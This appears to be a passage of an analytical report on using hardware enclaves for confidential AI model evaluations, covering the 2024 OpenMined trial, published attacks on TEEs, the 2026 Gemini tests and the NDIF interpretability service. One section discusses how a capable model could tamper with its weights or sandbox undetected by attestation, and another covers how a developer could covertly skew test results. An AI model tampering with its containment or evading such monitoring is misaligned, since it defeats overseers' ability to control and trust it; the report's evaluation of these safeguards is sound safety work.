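Beers and Toner report that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. OpenMined's figure of 28 minutes is consistent with this, but it also includes the drafting, the approvals and the transfer. By OpenMined's timings, the part after the transfer took less than 71 seconds.

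Beers and Toner don't explain where the two hours come from. The figure may be a loose upper limit for the whole session, or it may include work that OpenMined didn't time. OpenMined's figures are better to use, because the people who ran the trial published them and said what they covered.

Neither figure includes the preparation, which required both organisations to set up servers and get permission to take part. OpenMined wanted to assess how long the permissions took, but its account gives no number. For a large company with a legal department, getting permission could easily take longer than everything else combined.

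The 71 seconds are also a poor guide to how long a test of a modern model would take. The smallest version of GPT-2 takes up about half a gigabyte. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 4,000 times as much. OpenMined attributes most of the delay to immature software and cites a slowdown of less than 5% from the GPU enclave itself. That is encouraging, but a developer testing a model of that size would still have to move two terabytes.

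### What the trial did not try

The researcher could see the model's full architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2 but wouldn't be with a current commercial model. OpenMined was working on a fix that would let the researcher specify operations on the model without seeing the code that carries them out.

The trial also covered only inference, which means giving a trained model inputs and collecting its outputs. Nobody read activations, computed gradients or fine-tuned the model. OpenMined justified leaving these out by arguing that other kinds of evaluation already exist as Python code and could run in the same setup. This is probably right about the computing, since the researcher could import any Python package. Reviewing the results would be harder, though, because an Anthropic employee can quickly see that a test score reveals nothing important but would need much longer to check a table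 of activations.

Model size is another difficulty, because GPT-2 fits easily on one GPU while the largest models need many. Gu and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA had turned off confidential mode across multiple GPUs in the then-current release for the H100 generation. Beers and Toner wrote that scaling up would take a lot of engineering but that the foundational research problems had been solved. OpenMined, however, warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might leak proprietary information about a model, and said that this needed research.

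The trial was a rehearsal with stand-ins, and it showed that a government body and an AI company could agree on a piece of code and run it together in an enclave. As far as OpenMined knew, nobody had publicly done this with H100s before. The trial produced no finding about any model that people were worried about, and it didn't test security, since nobody tried to steal anything. Using stand-ins was sensible at the time. OpenMined described GPU enclaves as still in public beta, and NVIDIA had advised customers in 2023 to use only representative data on its early versions.

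### Attacks on the memory

Researchers have since broken the protections of AMD's and Intel's enclaves several times. Some of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

In September 2025 KU Leuven announced an attack called Battering RAM, which its researchers had developed with the University of Birmingham. It used a board that cost less than 50 euros and gave access to protected memory on both AMD and Intel servers. An attacker would need physical access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff can get, and the attack leaves no trace. SecurityWeek reported that the board worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, though the researchers expected a better board to work with its successor, DDR5.

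A month later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did it with DDR5 in *TEE.fail*. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They exploited a weakness in how servers encrypt memory. With the same key and memory address, the same data always produce the same encrypted data. Someone watching the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and, with enough control over the machine, use them to work out a secret.

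The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date. With it they could sign a false report that any software they chose was running in an enclave. They also passed off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so a GPU job could pass NVIDIA's check while running unprotected. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. This undermines the third check described above, because a party could compare every hash correctly and still send its secret to the attacker.

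De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, made the physical part easier still. Their board uses $159 worth of parts, takes minutes to install and works at the memory's full speed. It discards selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as though they were current. The encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypt correctly. The attack affects AMD and Intel enclaves, and on Intel's TDX the researchers used it to forge attestation. After one visit to install the board, the attacker can do everything else through software.

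AMD and Intel mostly answered that their products weren't designed to stop such attacks. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD announced no fix for Battering RAM because the attack was outside the product's published threat model, the list of attacks it is supposed to stop. AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel restated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that attacks of this type were out of scope. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. In at least one case, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD provided fixes for a flaw that required physical access, even though it considered the flaw out of scope.

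NVIDIA's white paper lists stopping memory interposers as a goal of the H100's confidential mode. It leaves the encryption of the server's main memory to the processor makers, who exclude this attack from the threats they defend against. These positions are consistent, but a customer who read only NVIDIA's paper could easily think that an enclave like the one in the 2024 trial was safe from interposer boards like these.

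### Attacks by the host's own software

Other attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes one that needs only control of the hypervisor, which every cloud company has. Schlüter and Shinde changed a setting so that AMD's security processor read outdated data, which let them switch on debugging in a protected virtual machine and then read and change its memory. The attack worked every time. AMD accepted that this one was in scope and issued an advisory.

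In November 2026, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reported two more attacks on AMD's enclaves. To use Mior, an attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test of Mior, researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, which could then pass attestation as the harmless one. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD's first fixes for both attacks dated from August, but it planned to send server makers the remaining firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior.

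OpenMined's account doesn't give the generation of the AMD processor used in the 2024 trial, so it is hard to tell which of these attacks would have worked on it. StackWarp, an attack on protected virtual machines, probably would have. CISPA, a German security research centre, lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected.

AMD is more willing to patch these flaws than to address physical attacks. An evaluator can refuse to send its questions unless the latest firmware is installed. But that helps only once a fix exists, and Schlüter and Shinde told AMD about their attack in September 2025, almost a year before they presented it.

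### Mistakes around the enclave

Even if the chip works perfectly, the people who build a system around it can leave security gaps. Meta uses AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, the same combination as in the trial, to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the system before launch and reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

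One flaw was that the system loaded some settings after taking its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used them to load extra code, and the attestation report would still have looked correct. Another flaw was that reports contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have kept its report and keys and used them indefinitely to impersonate a genuine server. Meta fixed both. It resolved 16 of the issues fully and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unresolved.

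Trail of Bits concluded that these were mistakes in one system and not flaws in the basic idea, but expected other teams to repeat them. That seems likely for AI evaluations too. A small evaluator would find it hard to pay for an audit like this one, and might have to trust that the developer or OpenMined got the details right.

The connection to the enclave may be another weakness. Attestation proves which software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the data to a compromised machine after the client had checked a genuine one.

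### When the host is also a party

According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, nobody had to trust the cloud provider, so either party could run the enclave on its own internal cloud. That advice looks much weaker now, because a company that runs its own data centre can open the servers and controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, which is all the access these attacks need. Chuang and colleagues give advice that is nearly the opposite of OpenMined's. They say users must make sure that they trust their cloud.

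What this means for a test depends on who the host is:

| Host | Secrets within its reach | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The evaluator's questions | Training on them to get a better score |
| The evaluator | The developer's weights | Running, studying or passing on the model |
| An outside cloud company | Both | Depends on its other business, such as selling a rival model |

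Microsoft, an outside party, hosted the 2024 trial. In the 2026 tests of a Gemini model, Google supplied both the model and the cloud. When the developer hosts the test, the weights conveniently stay in its own data centre, but the evaluator bears all the risk.

An enclave is still useful in that case because it keeps prompts from leaking into training data by accident and prevents employees without special access to the server from reading them. To get the questions, the developer would have to attack its own machine on purpose, and a contract can forbid that. An evaluator with an ordinary benchmark may reasonably accept the remaining risk, since few companies would risk such a scandal for a slightly better score. A government with secret questions about biological weapons has more to lose and might not accept it.

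Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the chip is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific chips known to be in one. Meta added controls on which processors its system would trust. These measures work well against an outsider who sets up a fake server at home, but do little against a host whose own data centre is the approved location. Shutting down the enclave after the test doesn't solve that problem either, because the host could have installed an interposer before the test began.

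A host with no stake in the result would be safer because it would have less reason to cheat, provided that both parties could also inspect the machine. They would still be relying on the host's honesty, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

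## The 2026 enclave tests of a proprietary Gemini model

In the summer of 2026, two outside bodies tested a commercial language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave, with real secrets on both sides. Google had a stake in the result, since it supplied the model and ran it in its own cloud. Isaac and colleagues announced the tests on 27 August and called them double-blind, meaning only that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the prompts. Everyone knew which model was under test, unlike in a double-blind medical trial, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug.

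The partners describe the tests as a world first, which is true in a narrow sense. Trask and colleagues mention that a medical project had already evaluated encrypted imaging models in the same Google service, but the new tests used one company's commercial language model and another organisation's closed benchmark. The partners also call the model "frontier-class", which is generous, since Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and had been on general sale for about a year.

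### AVERI's prompts and Singapore's

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first test. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to press for outside audits of the leading AI companies' models (Fortune, 2026). AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to hazardous requests. The industry consortium MLCommons runs the benchmark.

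According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. Private prompts lose some of their value once a company has received them, so MLCommons keeps a reserve of replacements. AVERI's prompts came from this reserve, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

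Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues describe this test in little more than a sentence and don't say how many prompts it used or who graded the answers, so most of what follows is about AVERI's test.

The tests ran on a single Google Cloud virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU and Intel's TDX protecting the main memory. The machine ran Confidential Space, Google's system for running agreed programs in an enclave, and PySyft handled the submissions and approvals. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for 40 billion parameters at two bytes each or 80 billion at one byte, so Flash-Lite can't be larger than that unless Google kept part of the model elsewhere. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, point out that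 the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive, though Google was evidently willing to reveal this limit.

### When the code is secret too

In an old computer science puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can solve it easily with an enclave. Both read a short program that compares two numbers and prints the name of the richer person, check that the enclave is running that program, and send in their balances.

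The solution works because the program isn't secret, but in a model evaluation it often is. The code that runs Gemini contains Google's trade secrets, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades. Each side would have to approve a program it couldn't read, even though the program would have access to that side's secrets.

Approval can fail as a safeguard even when the reviewer can read all the code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, describes a flaw in PySyft up to version 0.9.5 and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. Once someone had approved submitted code, the server ran it without isolating it or checking it for dangerous operations, so a single bad line that the reviewer missed could compromise the whole server. The Gemini tests used a later version, 0.10, but approval offers very little protection if a human reviewer is the only safeguard and some of the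 code is blacked out.

Trask and colleagues rely on the fact that even a very secret program consists of small steps that aren't secret. A language model mostly multiplies and adds tensors (arrays of numbers), using functions from public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The secret is how the developer combines these functions. So the developer may hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only operations on an allow-list, none of which can send data over a network. An OpenMined tool, syft-restrict, checks the hidden lines when the developer submits them and confirms the result to the evaluator.

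In this simplified version, `x` is the evaluator's prompt in numerical form, and `W` and `b` are weights:

```
allowed = {matmul, add, softmax}

# Program A
h = matmul(x, W)
y = add(h, b)        # hidden line: "add" is on the list, so accept

# Program B
h = matmul(x, W)
send(x, google)      # hidden line: "send" is not on the list, so reject
```

The last line of each program is blacked out for the evaluator. In program A, the hidden line adds two tensors and stores the result in the enclave's memory. The evaluator doesn't know which tensors the line adds, but addition can't open a connection, so the prompt stays in the enclave. In program B, the hidden line would send the prompt to Google. The checker rejects program B without having to work out what the rest of the program does.

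The rule is less convincing when the evaluator is the one hiding code. Suppose the evaluator's hidden line is `score = add(W, 0)`. It also calls nothing but addition and never touches the network, but the score the evaluator receives at the end is now a copy of the weights. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's list must leave out operations that leak the developer's intellectual property. But whether addition leaks anything depends on what it adds and who gets the answer, and a list of permitted names specifies neither. An easy fix is to give the evaluator's code only the text of the model's answers, which is enough for a benchmark like AILuminate but not for research that needs the model's internals.

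The allow-list also does not show that the hidden code runs the model as claimed. A developer could use ordinary arithmetic to blend in a second, more cautious set of weights, which would make the evaluator's results wrong even though its prompts stayed safe. A hidden routine could also run more slowly on some prompts than on others, and a host could time it from outside to learn about the prompts. Google had little reason to try either in a pilot without a published score, but a company whose licence or reputation depended on the result might.

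### The seven steps

The full procedure that Trask and colleagues set out runs as follows:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and grading code. They agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The host can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
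4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or mock benchmark for the other to practise on. For ordinary chat prompts they can skip this and name a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, with some lines blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, sees the confirmation that the hidden lines use only permitted operations, and approves or refuses.
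7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

In this order, the secrets enter the enclave before anyone has approved the code. If an evaluator refused at step 6, its prompts would already be on the other side's machine, and it would have to trust the enclave to leave them unused and then erase them. In the 2024 trial with Anthropic, the model and questions moved only after both sides had signed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the Gemini tests in that safer order too, so the partners may not have followed the list exactly.

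### Where practice fell short of the design

Trask and colleagues are open about several gaps. Comparing their design with what they report about AVERI's test gives this:

| Design | AVERI's test |
|---|---|
| Hidden code calls only allow-listed operations | Some of Google's proprietary routines escaped both inspection and the allow-list |
| Anyone can rebuild the software from public source and get the same hash | Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of Google's guest operating system |
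| Each side checks the attestation report without relying on a central service | Google's services signed and verified the report |
| Aggregate metrics go to the evaluator | AVERI decrypted the full answers and graded them |

The first gap is the most serious, because the allow-list was meant to solve the problem of secret code. To use it fully, Google would have had to rebuild Flash-Lite from open-source components, and the team decided this was too big a job. Google had trained the model on its own TPU chips, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, and was now running it on an NVIDIA chip, which may have added to the difficulty. AVERI knew about the unchecked routines and accepted them. Trask and colleagues don't say what share of the code was unchecked.

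For those routines, AVERI had to rely on Google's assurances and on whatever limits the rest of the system imposed. Google's model server received its prompts through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. This keeps the normal traffic off the network but wouldn't stop a program from opening its own network connection.

Google publishes the operating system's source code and the hashes that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build also uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can build an identical file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had released, but couldn't confirm for itself that this version came from the published source.

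Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. Trask and colleagues concede that this increases the trust an evaluator has to place in Google.

All of these gaps favour Google. The enclave was meant to hide AVERI's prompts from Google, yet Google wrote the unchecked code, built the operating system, vouched for the enclave and owned the building it stood in. The physical attacks on Intel's TDX are also much easier for a company that runs the data centre. Google's model weights were safer than AVERI's prompts, because the weights never left Google's cloud and the evaluators received only text.

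Google could have seen the evaluator's test prompts only by deliberately subverting its own system, so Isaac and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The pilot still protected the prompts better than an ordinary interface would have, and it probably worked well against accidental leaks into training data.

MLCommons could check for a leak later. If a future Gemini model did much better on the prompts AVERI used than on similar prompts still in the reserve, that would suggest the used prompts had leaked. The comparison would also have to run in an enclave, because running it elsewhere would expose the prompts.

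AVERI also couldn't tell whether it had the same Gemini model that Google's customers use. An enclave can show that a particular file is running, but someone still has to match that file to the one behind the public service, and Trask and colleagues describe no such step. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting hosted by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, says that proving which model version is running is technically tractable and commercially useful. Such proof would be a sensible addition to a test like this one.

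### Full answers, graded by hand

The design diagram shows the enclave grading the answers and sending the evaluator only aggregate metrics, such as the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply. AVERI used a simpler method, encrypting its prompts before the run, decrypting the prompts and answers afterwards, and having its own staff grade the answers.

MLCommons normally grades AILuminate with specialised models that decide which answers break the rules, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. To do this inside the enclave, AVERI would also have needed to load those models and get Google to approve them. For a small test, human graders were probably the better choice anyway, since they can notice problems that the scoring rules don't cover.

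Because Gemini's full answers left the enclave, keeping them secret depended on AVERI, which had to protect whatever the model had written about weapons and cyberattacks. Google had to accept that full answers would leave, although the diagram showed only totals leaving. A few answers from a public model reveal almost nothing that a paying customer couldn't collect, but a developer might object to sharing full answers from an unreleased model or one without its usual refusals.

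### No public score

According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative remarks and some small-scale figures. The partners have described in some detail how AVERI asked Gemini about nerve agents without Google seeing the questions, but they published no scores and nothing about Gemini's answers. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for their "methodology and findings", but that report has no findings about how Gemini behaved.

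That is defensible for a pilot meant to try out the method, but the public got less from it than from the Dailymotion study, which at least produced a published result. The confidential report also raises a problem for future tests, because more useful feedback from AVERI gives away more of the benchmark. If AVERI found a bad answer, Google would need to know roughly what the question was to fix the model.

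Trask and colleagues also don't report the number of prompts, the price of the computing or the hours that lawyers and engineers put in. They say that running a model in an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing time, but the figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, and they give no measurement for Gemini. They also say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing. That is believable, though their evidence is the 2024 trial, in which everyone used public stand-ins, and lawyers presumably take longer over a real model.

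Brundage said that AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several of those companies, including Google DeepMind.

The partners were otherwise fairly close. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and its lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and the nonprofit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks Google for early funding and names Brundage and Google's William Isaac among the people who guided PySyft over the years. AVERI also had representatives in the MLCommons working groups that wrote the benchmark's rules. The field is small and none of these ties look improper, but the people who judged the protections good enough had mostly helped build them or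 wanted them to succeed, and they don't report asking anyone to try to break in.

### Could attestation stop a model that tampers?

Near the end of their report, Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also be used to test very capable models in subjects such as hacking. They suggest that if the model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or the software around it, the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt at once.

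Their own description of attestation makes this hard to believe. The enclave takes the hash as the software loads, so later changes in memory don't alter it. Suppose an enclave starts at nine o'clock and records the hash of its test software. At ten, the model finds a bug and rewrites part of that software in memory. If the evaluator asks for a new report at eleven, the report will still contain the hash from nine. The evaluator would see no mismatch, and nothing in the procedure would stop the machine if there were one.

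Trask and colleagues make a similar point earlier. They warn that if an enclave allowed remote login, an administrator could log in and change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash, so the operating system has to disable remote login. If attestation doesn't stop an administrator from doing this, it won't stop a model with the same level of control.

The hash may also not have covered the model's weights, which would matter if the model managed to edit them. Google streamed the weights into the enclave during startup, and Trask and colleagues say the enclave measures the layers from the firmware to the application, without mentioning the weights.

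Engineers could build the system described in the paper, but they would need a monitor that repeatedly hashes the software and the weights, can shut the machine down, and runs where the model can't reach it. The enclave wouldn't provide this monitor by itself, and it makes containing the model harder in one respect. The host can't look inside the enclave, so the people responsible for containment would see less of what the model was doing than they would on an ordinary server.

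### Prompts in, answers out

AVERI and the Singapore institute could send prompts, and AVERI could read and grade the answers. This was black-box access, the lowest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. AVERI could check for harmful answers to its own prompts, but without access to activations, gradients or fine-tuning, it couldn't look inside Gemini for signs that the model recognised the test, or retrain it to see whether a suppressed ability came back.

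The enclave improved the test's secrecy much more than its depth. This helps a benchmark owner like MLCommons, which mainly needs to keep its questions secret, but it does little for the interpretability researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed.

Deeper access in an enclave seems technically possible. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells enclave hosting, describe a system designed by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. It would let an auditor record and alter activations and compute gradients with respect to the input, while other controls limit what the auditor takes away. Pour Demain tested part of this design on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It read the activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Like the 2024 trial, this was a rehearsal, because an open model has no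 secret weights to protect.

The measurements give a better idea of the cost than the 5% figure does. Plain prompting of GLM-5.1 was 6.7% slower in confidential mode. With vllm-lens attached, the slowdown was 33.4%. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings in seconds for another model, which help to explain the difference:

| Set-up | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
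| Plain prompting | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Plain prompting, no replay | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Reading activations, no replay | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

A GPU gets its instructions from the main processor, and a language model needs hundreds of them for every token. To save time, the software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool that reads activations has to run its own code at each layer, which a replay would skip, so replay has to be turned off. Each instruction then crosses the link between processor and GPU separately, and in confidential mode, encryption slows every crossing.

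The middle row shows that turning off replay causes nearly all of the extra slowdown, even when nobody reads activations. The percentages also understate the wait. Reading activations in the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as plain prompting outside it. Most of the added time comes from losing replay, which would also slow researchers on an ordinary server. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could keep replay for layers nobody is reading. Even without that, a fivefold wait is tolerable for most research, and deciding which activations may leave the enclave looks like the harder problem.

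Model size is also still an obstacle. The Gemini tests used one GPU, and the GLM-5.1 work used eight. *AViD Workshop 2026* judges current confidential computing generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues say their next steps are encrypted clusters of many machines and software that would hide a model's architecture from the evaluator. Until somebody builds these, developers can offer this kind of test only for their small models, which are not the ones that worry people most.

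### The agreement with NIST

Isaac and colleagues single out tests by government bodies as a case in which keeping the prompts secret matters most. The United States had already shown an interest in March 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will use PySyft and its successors to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The reasons it lists for confidentiality include commercial secrets, data protection and national security.

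Besides testing chatbots for dangerous knowledge, NIST wants to measure AI's effects in real workplaces, such as gains in productivity, which would require access to employers' private data. This workplace research is closer to the Christchurch Call pilots than to the Gemini tests. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and advice on best practice.

The announcement includes no timetable, model name or results. In its account of the Gemini tests five months later, OpenMined thanks many supporters but doesn't mention CAISI. Auditors may want guidance fairly soon, because an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. Carly Tryens, who wrote AVERI's account of its test, complains that rules like this demand security and privacy without explaining how to achieve them. A NIST standard could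 at least specify whether a developer may both host the enclave and verify its attestation, as Google did.

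## Restricted remote execution on open models: the National Deep Inference Fabric

The evaluators who tested Gemini could not see its internals. Researchers who want to read or change a model's activations mostly use open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the largest of these are hard to run because of their size. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so a university would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs just to load them. It would also need engineers who could split the model across those GPUs and adapt each experiment to the split.

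The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models running on shared hardware. Researchers write an experiment on their own laptops with a free Python package called NNsight, send it to NDIF, and get back the numbers they asked for. This is close to what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, but the models' weights are already public, so NDIF's restrictions protect the server and its users.

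### Who pays, and why

In May 2024 the NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University in Boston to set up the service, noting that language models often have more than 100 billion parameters. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern, leads the project. HigherGov's database of government awards has a page titled *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems* that shows the commitment rising from about $1.6 million to $6.2 million, so the money seems to arrive in stages. The GPUs are part of Delta, an NSF-supported supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

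An ordinary computing cluster is a poor substitute, even with enough GPUs. Research groups reserve whole machines on a cluster, so each group has to load its own copy of a model and keep the machines reserved while it studies the results. NDIF's *The Fabric* points out that a single experiment may need the model for only a fraction of a second. Keeping one copy loaded for many people to use is much cheaper.

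In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far academic research had fallen behind the best models. They took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research and looked up how the largest open model in each scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40% (guessing gets 25%), although much better open models were already available.

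They attribute this partly to hardware and engineering. That is plausible, but some researchers would choose small models anyway because they are quicker to work with and easier to understand. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week European pilot of NDIF's software that supports the second explanation. The 16 participating researchers could use a model with 70 billion parameters but mostly used one with 8 billion and the very small GPT-2.

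### Patching one activation

Activation patching was among the methods the European researchers used most. It tests whether a model uses the information at a particular place inside it, and an ordinary chat interface does not support it.

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a good language model predicts "Rome". Somewhere along the way, it must have used information about the Colosseum. A researcher can look for this information by reading activations, but a model may carry information in an activation and never use it. To find out, the researcher replaces the activation with one from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes. This takes three runs:

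1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which gives "Paris", and keep the activation at one layer and one token.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt unchanged, to confirm that it gives "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at the same layer and position with the one from step 1. Let the remaining layers run as usual.

If the third run gives "Paris", that one activation carried enough information to change the answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows this in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers replaced the layer 20 activation for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the one for "Tower". The model then completed the Colosseum prompt with "Paris".

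Most patches have a smaller effect than this, so researchers measure how much the scores move. If *s* is the score the model gives to a possible next word, the effect of a patch is

$$\Delta = \big[s(\text{Paris}) - s(\text{Rome})\big]_{\text{patched}} - \big[s(\text{Paris}) - s(\text{Rome})\big]_{\text{unpatched}}$$

Suppose "Paris" scores 10 and "Rome" 16 without the patch, and 12 and 15 with it. The difference (Paris minus Rome) rises from −6 to −3, so Δ is 3. The model still answers "Rome", but the patch halves its lead over "Paris".

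A single patch shows only that the information at one place was enough to change one answer. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, and may use a different place for another pair of landmarks. Researchers therefore repeat the test at every layer and token, with many pairs of prompts. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so a full sweep over a ten-token prompt takes 1,260 patched runs for each pair.

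### From the laptop to the server and back

In NNsight, a simplified version of the experiment looks like this. It leaves out the unpatched run.

```
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct")

with model.session(remote=True):

    with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
        tower = model.model.layers[20].output[0][:, 5, :]

    with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
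        model.model.layers[20].output[0][:, 5, :] = tower
        answer = model.lm_head.output[0][-1].argmax(dim=-1).save()
```

The number 5 is the position of the last token of the landmark's name in both prompts, counting from zero and including a marker at the start of the text. The final line finds the word with the highest score.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens to such code in the original design, and the NNsight guide fills in how the service handles a request:

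1. The first line downloads a description of the model, with the names and sizes of its parts but no weights. An ordinary laptop can hold this easily.
2. `trace` opens a block of code that NNsight holds back instead of running at once. The laptop has no activations to copy, so the block has to wait for the server.
3. NNsight records the operations in the block as an intervention graph and writes it out in JSON, a plain text format.
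4. Because of `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF. The server checks the researcher's access key and puts the request in the queue for that model.
5. A router passes the request to the GPUs that hold the model. A very large model sits on them in shards, each with a slice of the weights. The first shard forwards the whole graph to the others, and they run the model together, carrying out the researcher's operations when they reach the right layer.
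6. The first shard collects the results, and the laptop downloads them. It receives only the values marked `.save()`.

In this example, the laptop receives one number, which stands for the word "Paris". The `tower` activation stays on the server, which discards it afterwards.

The intervention graph in step 3 has nodes for values and nodes for operations. Arrows lead from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to its result. The model's calculation has the same form, so the server can join the two graphs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the arrows that carry values out of the model "getters" and those that carry them back in "setters". In the patching experiment, the getter reads the activation for "Tower" and the setter writes it over the one for "um".

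The joined graph must not contain a loop. If a getter reads a value *v* and a setter writes to an operation *a*, the model can't have a path leading from *a* to *v*. In practice, a researcher can use a value read at layer 5 to change layer 20, but can't do the reverse in the same run, because layer 5 finishes before layer 20 runs.

### NNsight now runs Python code

NNsight has changed since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote their paper. According to the NNsight guide, the package now extracts the block's source code, compiles it and runs it as ordinary Python. The code pauses whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet.

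Remote requests very probably work the same way, with NDIF now receiving packaged source code instead of a graph. The guide shows researchers printing messages and filling ordinary Python lists inside a remote run. The contents page of the NNsight technical documentation also lists a "Python Module Whitelist" for remote execution, which is useful mainly when a server runs other people's Python.

This lets researchers write an ordinary `if` statement that patches an activation only when it exceeds a threshold, which is awkward in a computation graph built before any values exist. When something fails, the error message also points to the line they wrote.

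Python programs are harder to run safely than intervention graphs, because a program can open files, start other programs and connect to the network unless the server prevents it. An intervention graph works like an allow-list, the method Google and its partners used for hidden code in the Gemini tests. In principle, the graph can contain only operations the server recognises. These are mostly arithmetic on tensors and none opens files, so a malicious researcher can't open a file with it.

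Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made the same point about Garçon, an internal tool that lets Anthropic's researchers inspect and alter large models. Garçon runs whatever code they write, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered it unsafe for several users to share one copy of a model. Each user needed a separate copy, which is expensive. NDIF still shares its models among users, so if it now runs Python too, it depends on a good sandbox (a closed-off environment for running unvetted code). A list of permitted imports isn't enough, because Python's built-in `open` function, for example, can read and write files without importing anything.

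### What the restrictions protect

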